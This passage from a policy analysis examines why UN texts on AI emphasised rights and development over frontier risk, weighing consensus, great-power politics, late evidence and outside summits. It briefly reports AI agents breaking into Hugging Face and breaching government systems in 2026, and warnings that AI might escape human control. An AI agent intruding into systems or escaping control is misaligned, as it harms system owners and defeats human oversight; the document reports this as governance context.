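However, a few leaders had talked about existential risk in 2023. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI* (2023), a collection of the relevant passages, places Israel and the United Kingdom among the governments that wanted serious global action, and describes Malta as completely dismissive. Israel and the United Kingdom both sponsored resolution 78/265 six months later, but that joint text contains nothing about existential risk.

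### Where frontier risk gained attention

Frontier risk gained attention even where rights were also being discussed. Türk raised it at the Human Rights Council in a speech that was mostly about rights. Bengio told the Security Council in 2025 that AI might escape human control, and he described this technical problem as a threat to human rights and dignity. The Scientific Panel covered both frontier risk and rights in July 2026.

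A weaker version of the claim has better support. The most detailed work on loss of control, including the Panel's brief on AI agents and the 2026 proposals to the Security Council, contained little about rights. But computer scientists and company executives did most of that work, and they would probably have focused on tests and incident reports whatever language the rest of the UN used.

### Development and the need for consensus

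Development could also plausibly take attention from frontier risk, because many governments came to the UN to discuss it. In 2023 UN staff used AI to analyse the General Debate speeches of 178 leaders and ministers. UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023) lists those concerns as climate, development and peace. Human rights and AI were not among them.

The Assembly also discussed both of its 2024 AI resolutions under an agenda item on following up the UN's economic and social conferences. That gave drafters good reason to explain how AI would help meet the Sustainable Development Goals, and much less reason to discuss what to do if an AI agent escaped human control. But UN drafters refer to those goals so routinely that the number of references may greatly overstate how much thought they gave them. High counts alone are therefore weak evidence that development displaced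 frontier risk, just as they would be for rights.

AI also competed with unrelated issues for leaders' attention. Just Security's *Artificial intelligence at 2024 United Nations* says that in September 2024, the month leaders adopted the Compact, their discussions focused mainly on the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan, humanitarian emergencies, the climate crisis and sustainable development.

The need for consensus would explain why rights and safety wording both became weaker. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation found that the Compact grew vaguer as negotiators looked for wording everyone could support. The resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue took months to negotiate (Mishra and Manger, 2025, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*).

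Drafts of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) also became narrower on military AI. The second revision, in June 2025, mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the earlier Compact. By 17 July, diplomats had rewritten the passage to expressly limit the work of both new bodies to that domain. The change kept part of frontier risk off the agenda, and it was not obviously connected to human rights.

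But the same governments agreed in the Pact for the Future that nuclear war could pose an existential threat to humanity, so consensus alone doesn't explain why they wrote nothing similar about AI.

### Large powers and late evidence

American opposition came too late to explain the texts of 2024. The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265 and was taking part in international work on AI safety at the time. Drafters could still have left out wording that they expected Washington or Beijing to reject, but the published drafts don't show whether they did. American opposition explains much more about 2026, when the danger was on the Security Council's agenda and the Council took no decision.

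The timing of the evidence fits the rise in attention better. Governments adopted all four negotiated texts in the table before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Within ten weeks of the break-in, Türk had warned of existential risk, the Panel had published a brief on loss of control and the Security Council had met. The Center on International Cooperation describes that meeting as taking place amid breaches of government systems by agents and calls from within the industry to slow down.

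Critics of the UN want governments to prevent catastrophes before there is proof, and scientists had warned of extinction from AI since at least 2023. If officials waited for an incident, the critics are right that the UN was slow, but it may have been slow because officials wanted evidence, not because they favored rights.

### AI summits and agreements outside the UN

Governments could also discuss frontier risk outside the UN. In November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and also wrote that governments needed to address the protection of human rights. The short declaration thus covered both subjects four months before resolution 78/265.

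At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable. Frontier risk then became less prominent. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and the main statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain and the United States did not sign the statement, and Britain complained that it did too little on national security.

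India called the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. It had told the General Assembly that the watchwords would be "inclusion and impact", according to Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*. So frontier risk received less attention even in a series of meetings that governments had created to discuss it, and access and economic opportunity mostly took its place.

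The summits may have made safety-minded governments less willing to push for frontier wording at the UN in 2024. The UN's slow pace was another reason to look elsewhere. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus* called the wait until 2026 for the first full Global Dialogue "an eternity in AI timelines" and pointed to processes that would continue in the meantime, including the EU's AI Act and the G7.

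The United States and China agreed bilaterally on 25 September 2026, two days after the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI, to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with talks due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House wrote of "SI" incidents, short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Economic officials had discussed early warnings of AI threats before the leaders met, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

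Few details are public. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described China's one-page statement as light on detail, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Even so, the United States accepted a communication channel with its main rival in the same week that it told the Security Council not to drift towards global governance. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping said the technology must develop under human control. Their differences over existential risk evidently didn't prevent the two governments from agreeing that an AI incident might require direct communication.

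Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China but few of the smaller countries that complain of being given rules they did not help write.

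The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance as proceeding at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, the narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's universal processes, where the other efforts might eventually be brought together. On that view, work outside the UN does not necessarily weaken it.

### How the explanations fit the sequence of events

The ratings below are judgements about how well each explanation accounts for an event by itself.

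| Event | Rights language | Development | Consensus | Large powers | Late evidence | Other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024: resolution 78/265 omits existential risk | Partly | Well | Well | Poorly | Well | Partly |
| April to September 2024: negotiators cut safety wording from the Compact | Poorly | Partly | Well | Partly | Poorly | Partly |
| 2025 to 2026: frontier risk loses prominence at the AI summits | Poorly | Well | Partly | Partly | Poorly | Poorly |
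| September 2026: loss of control reaches two UN councils | Poorly | Poorly | Partly | Poorly | Well | Poorly |
| By early December 2026: the UN has set no binding limits | Poorly | Partly | Well | Well | Poorly | Partly |

The claim that rights language has crowded out frontier risk is best supported by resolution 78/265, which has the highest rate of rights language in the word counts and none of the frontier-risk terms. The events of September 2026 fit the claim least well, because the UN's most senior human rights official helped put frontier risk on the agenda.

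Late evidence is the only explanation that accounts well for September 2026, but it can't explain the cuts to the Compact, since evidence of dangerous behaviour did not get weaker between April and September 2024. The need for consensus is rated only "partly" for September 2026 because it explains why attention grew in speeches and meetings, which don't require agreement, but not why it grew then. The use of other forums explains that month poorly because frontier risk was returning to the UN while governments were still making agreements outside it.

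A negotiation in 2027 will help distinguish between these explanations. Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue must consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Compact. If governments include both human rights and loss of control, that will be further evidence against crowding out. If they omit loss of control despite the incidents of 2026, a lack of evidence will no longer explain the omission well, and the need for consensus and the large powers' objections will look more important. The claim that rights language crowds out frontier risk would gain real support if rights advocates had asked for the omission.
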